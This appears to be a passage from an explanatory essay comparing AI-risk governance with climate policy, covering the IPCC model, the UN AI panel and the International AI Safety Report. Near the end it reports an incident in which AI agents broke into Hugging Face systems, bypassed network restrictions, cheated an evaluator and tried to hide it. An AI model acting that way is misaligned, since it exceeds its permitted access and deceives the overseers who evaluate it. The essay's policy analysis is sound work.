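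Compliance should be easier with AI in one respect, because a government that wanted to restrict the largest training runs would have few companies to watch, whereas greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, farms and boilers. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China has 15%, and that at several steps in making advanced chips a single company has at least 80% of the market. But Bengio acknowledges that software is easy to change and hide, and that cheaper training methods could make control of the chips useless.

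Stopping AI development might also have a drawback with no close parallel in climate policy. Cowen expects AI to lower the total risk to humanity, because better science would help against dangers such as engineered pathogens. If he is right, a delay that prevented one catastrophe could expose people to another. He admits that nobody has a scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers total risk.

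The case for acting early on climate change rested partly on how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Most AI development is different, because models would not keep improving if companies stopped training larger ones. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download the trained system and the developer cannot then recall or repair it if someone finds a dangerous flaw. The climate argument applies fully to these models, so governments have to act before release.

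### Making something safe before it exists

LeCun told Griffiths in 2023 that nobody could make human-level AI safe before inventing it. He also bet that systems like ChatGPT, which produce text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years and that more controllable designs would replace them.

LeCun's prediction runs until mid-2028, but events have mostly gone against it. Developers have turned language models into agents that write code and operate computers, and the most capable systems still derive from the design he expected to disappear. Researchers can now study and test the kind of systems that worry them, so the comparison with making turbojets safe in 1930 is much weaker, although superintelligence is still hypothetical. LeCun also said that if scaling up these models did lead to human-level intelligence, they would be "intrinsically unsafe". He didn't believe it would,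 but his argument gives anyone who now thinks he was wrong about that a reason to act early.

LeCun was also confident that people would not build machines they could not make safe. The record since then is mixed. In 2026 developers gave only selected organisations access to their best models for finding software flaws, but they had already built those models.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who argued on LeCun's side, thought society would withstand the shock. She told Griffiths that complex systems are fragile but also resilient, and that institutions and technologies form layers of protection. She also thought the press exaggerated what AI could do on its own. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out machines. She investigated and found that a human had suggested the idea and typed everything in.

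Her correction was sound in 2023, but agents now act on the web without a person typing for them. Her argument about resilience has held up better. The United Nations panel describes AI models that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers can use the same ability, so resilience depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws before attackers exploit them.

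The forecasts from 2026 are compatible with Mitchell's view. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel thought a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity was much less likely, and some members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws in time. That kind of resilience is a reason to prepare for accidents and report them, which is a form of early action.

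In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 essay for the research group fast.ai, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that humanity can collectively control the future of AI, perhaps more than it can control the future of climate change. They concluded that governments should put existing harms first and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superhuman AI. They still endorsed the precautionary principle.

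An episode in June 2026 supports the view that governments can control AI more easily than emissions. The United States government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which the company had already released. No government could have removed a comparable share of emissions with one order. Yet the United Nations panel puts capital spending by five large technology companies at about $650 billion a year in early 2026, and each new data centre gives its owners another reason to resist a halt. Greater control makes early action more likely to work, but it would also make waiting safer if governments could be sure of keeping that control.

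### Speed

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

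At that rate, the length grows tenfold in one year and about a hundredfold in two, the time the IPCC took to produce its first report. By the IPCC's 1990 estimate, uncontrolled emissions would warm the planet by 0.06°C in two years. Governments that negotiate over AI as slowly as they negotiate over climate will be relying on descriptions of obsolete systems.

Longer tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger, and the trend may slow. Rapid change also weakens the case for detailed rules, because legislators may write them for systems that soon disappear. But it strengthens Bengio's 2023 argument from lead time and the case for rules that take effect when systems reach set capabilities. Both optimists and pessimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

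Dahlgren observes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both debates also involve a point of no return. Climate scientists warn of temperatures beyond which further warming causes abrupt changes, and some AI researchers warn of systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave roughly even odds that once AI did nearly all research, it could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The United Nations panel cites reports that AI already writes 75% of developers' new code. If AI has such a threshold, waiting for proof is riskier than it is with gradual warming, because people might get that proof only by crossing the threshold.

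### What companies know and what they say

Bengio cites fossil fuel companies as evidence that firms will ignore the harm they do to everyone else. ExxonMobil is the best-known case. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed, and found 63% to 83% of the forecasts accurate, depending on the scoring method. During much of that time, the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was.

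In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), experts convened by the state's governor drew on the history of the fossil fuel and tobacco industries. They argued that governments need transparency and independent scrutiny because companies may know more about their products' dangers than they tell the public.

Unlike oil companies, the heads of AI companies warn people openly. In 2023 Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Oil companies had an interest in making their product seem harmless, but AI companies can gain from making theirs seem powerful. Mitchell called the claim that a system could destroy humanity "great marketing". Lazar and colleagues suspected that the signatories wanted rules that would entrench their own position, and distrusted people who hoped to profit from the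 danger while also being the ones to contain it. A warning from an AI company is therefore weaker evidence of danger than an oil company's private forecast, which its managers had no commercial reason to invent.

AI companies that warn openly about extinction can still be secretive about particular products. The United Nations panel found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. ExxonMobil's scientists relied on physics that academics also knew, and independent researchers reached similar forecasts without the company's help. Outsiders cannot do the same for an AI model they have never used, so the case for compulsory disclosure is stronger for AI than it was for oil.

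## Can a panel modelled on the IPCC work for AI?

Compulsory disclosure helps a government only if the government can understand what companies disclose. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Since 2018, politicians, researchers and company executives have proposed filling this gap with an AI panel modelled on the IPCC, and two bodies now do part of the IPCC's work for AI.

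### How the IPCC works

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Its authors form three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and how people can adapt, and the ways to limit warming.

As Bommasani explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), governments and organisations nominate experts for the IPCC, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The groups of experts settle disputes by argument, without voting. They express any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66% in every chapter and "very likely" at least 90%.

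Governments help choose the questions the IPCC addresses and comment on drafts. Their delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until they all accept it. This gives the summary political weight, because a government that has approved every sentence can't easily disown it. But the procedure is slow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says a full cycle takes six to seven years. He adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

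People who want early action on AI like the IPCC model because in 1990 the panel's scientists told governments which findings were certain and which were not, and governments agreed on a climate treaty two years later. A government facing the evidence dilemma can't wait for AI researchers to agree, but it can ask them what they agree on so far. A standing panel would also make somebody responsible for noticing when the evidence changes. That should appeal to sceptics too, since the panel would have to report if a danger turned out to be smaller than people feared.

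### Early proposals

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted the plan, which became the Global Partnership on AI. Fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched it in June 2020. The partnership kept the idea of international expert groups but never produced an IPCC-style assessment of the whole field, and it did not focus mainly on catastrophic risk.

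Interest revived in 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. Its co-authors included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper also described three other institutions, one to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, one to widen access to AI, and one to carry out joint safety research, much as Hassabis suggested that autumn.

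Ho and colleagues expected the commission to struggle with politicisation and the small amount of scientific research on advanced AI. The shortage is a serious problem for this kind of body, because a panel that only reviews existing research can't do much when there is little to review.

In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) outlined a narrower body, limited to safety and security. The panel would keep the IPCC's international membership and lack of regulatory power, and was meant to be free from political interference. The group that proposed it included three technology executives: Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

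They also gave the panel jobs that the IPCC doesn't have. It would estimate when AI would reach technological milestones, and help produce measures of progress where none existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property, so that developers would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. This is a sensible response to secrecy, but a panel that relies on companies' goodwill for its evidence has a reason not to offend them.

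### The International AI Safety Report

A few days later, governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a less formal assessment. Bengio chaired it, and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. Bommasani counts 96 expert authors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the UN.

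The writers included work that had not been peer-reviewed, because excluding it would have left out much of the newest research. They judged sources by originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. They also found a year too long to wait between editions, so they issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, followed in February.

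Bommasani calls the first edition the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, though he distinguishes synthesis from consensus-building. Bengio's team can report where researchers already agree, but it has no process like the IPCC's for bringing them to agreement. Bommasani, writing before the UN set up its panel, thought nobody else had one either. He wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on consensus-building.

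### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against the appointments, as did Paraguay, although two of the members are American.

According to Oweke, the negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the US.

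| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors, approve summaries | Nominate advisers | Appoint members through the General Assembly |

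The members first met in March. They released their preliminary report on 1 July, and Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said they had written it in about a month and a half. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The United Nations panel concluded that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and warned that AI could help novices with cyberattacks, fraud and the misuse of biotechnology. But it gave no probability of catastrophe, and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable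 AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

These findings are weaker than the IPCC's in 1990. The IPCC told governments that a particular harm was coming and roughly how fast, whereas the AI panel told them that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, a large omission from any assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The General Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to check new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. He said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth, as had happened to some extent in the political wrangling over the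 IPCC's summaries. Ressa added that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy.

This is a good reason for the scientists not to choose between policies, because that choice depends on how people value safety, freedom and growth. But the panel has not kept entirely to the rule, and has made what amount to mild recommendations. It called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Ressa told reporters that the panel's "strongest directional claim" was that governments should regulate the systems that spread persuasive content instead of policing individual posts.

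Bengio also argues for policies in his work outside the panel, as he said many scientists do. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, he called for the most advanced AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Climate scientists also advocate policies, and it would be odd to forbid it. But the panel had published a warning about loss of control two days earlier, and a diplomat who disliked licensing could easily have seen the warning and his call as a single campaign.

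### After the Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" global governance system, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), but the call doesn't bind any government. The next dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language roundup (Wang and Chen, 2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the summer's meetings did not bring the two leading AI powers together.

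The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself moved faster, publishing its first thematic brief on 21 September. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, and draws on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. The panel found that the agents had bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, with no human directing the individual steps.

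In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's members again gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments. In November a UN website listed another brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, in which the panel examined what countries need in order to benefit from AI and found that they don't have to develop the most advanced models themselves.

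### Slow reports and private evidence

The most common objection to an IPCC for AI is that it would be too slow. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year cycle, if the trend lasted that long. The panel largely answers this objection by publishing yearly reports and briefs. It published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after the activity ended.

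But Oweke notes that the faster briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive review. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". A serious error in such a document could damage the panel's authority for years, especially with governments that never wanted it. In the workshop on risk modelling by Jackson and colleagues, participants generally agreed that events such as a new attack or a much more capable model should trigger updates to risk models, rather than fixed dates alone. As a compromise, a panel could use the same rule to decide which briefs are urgent enough to justify less review.

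Secrecy is a harder problem. The IPCC can rely on published research because most climate science is public, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. The panel could examine the Hugging Face incident in detail only because the two companies disclosed what had happened and METR investigated. At the launch, Ressa called for giving independent evaluators access while protecting users' privacy.

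The experts at the workshop suggested that companies could report problems to a trusted third party, independent of governments and industry. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Either this or the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want would give the panel more to review. The panel can't replace those duties, and without them its findings will partly depend on what companies decide to publish.

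### Pressure towards caution

Jackson and colleagues also report a worry from the workshop that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. An AI panel would face similar pressure, because developers and their governments have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to make the risks look small.

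Consensus panels do not always underestimate warming. The world has warmed by a little over 0.2°C a decade since 1990, less than the IPCC's central estimate of 0.3°C, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than its scenario assumed. The UN also removed the most obvious source of pressure on its AI panel, since no government has to approve the panel's findings.

Negotiation among the members may still have made the report more cautious. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and explained that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre instead of the most alarming claim. She said it contained the minimum on which they all agreed, which slightly overstates the agreement, because under the report's disclaimer no member is expected to endorse every point. The need to agree would also have removed the most reassuring claims, so the report doesn't necessarily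 understate the danger.

The economist James Broughel argues that the IPCC model itself misleads policymakers. An assessment by consensus could do so if it gave one view where experts hold several, or if it dwelt on risks and ignored the cost of reducing them. The UN panel has avoided the worst of these problems by listing subjects on which the evidence is too weak for a conclusion and by describing AI's benefits at length. But it does not estimate what any policy would cost, so governments would need estimates from someone else before they adopted strong measures.

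### Who is responsible for the harm

Some critics accept the idea of a panel but dislike what this one has written. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the definition of AI through four official documents. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI as systems that people design to operate with some autonomy in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio thinks this wording will lead policymakers to overlook the people who make the decisions.

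Climate reports are clearer on this point, because since 1990 the IPCC has named human emissions as a cause of warming. But its main findings are about humanity in general, not particular companies. Salvaggio acknowledges that the UN panel also called "design and deployment decisions" the primary drivers of harm from manipulative content. His criticism is fair as a comment on the definition, which the panel could fix by adding a few words in 2027.

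Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a more fundamental criticism in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a puzzle about the model. In their view, OpenAI's agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal and weak rules and removed the legitimate options, so they took harmful shortcuts. Governments could simply hold companies liable, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe.

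The panel anticipated part of this, stating in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" do not imply humanlike minds and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". It also discussed liability, but pointed out that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. This is a strong reply for catastrophic harm, because no court can make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. For an incident the size of the one at Hugging Face, Tucker and colleagues are right that liability is reason enough to act. They also criticise the panel as opaque, and the resolution that created it did leave its rules of procedure undefined. The IPCC has a published conflict-of-interest policy, and this panel needs one at least as much because four of its members come from large technology companies.

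### Did the IPCC lead to action?

At the July launch, a reporter for the news agency AFP told the co-chairs that the IPCC had also described and explained the science 30 years ago, "and it didn't work". Bommasani views the IPCC more favourably. He links its six assessment reports to major climate agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for developed countries, and the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C.

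Emissions kept rising despite the agreements. Since 1990, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60%, roughly the size of the cut that the IPCC had said was needed. They might have risen further without the IPCC. But governments can accept a scientific report, sign a treaty based on it and still fail to do what the scientists said was necessary. They failed mostly because of cost, lobbying and the temptation to leave the cuts to others, which no scientific panel can remove.

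Bengio told the reporter that the UN had given the Global Dialogue the job of seeking agreement on policy. But the dialogue is a forum for discussion. Ho and colleagues also list the scientific panel that assesses the ozone layer as a precedent, alongside the IPCC. That panel reports to a more useful audience, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who have repeatedly tightened the treaty's limits on ozone-destroying chemicals as the evidence changed.

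An AI panel could have a similar role if governments passed the laws that Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2024, which would take effect when AI reached set capabilities. An independent scientific panel is an obvious candidate to judge when that had happened. Its judgments would then lead directly to restrictions, so companies and governments would have much more reason to press it for cautious findings.
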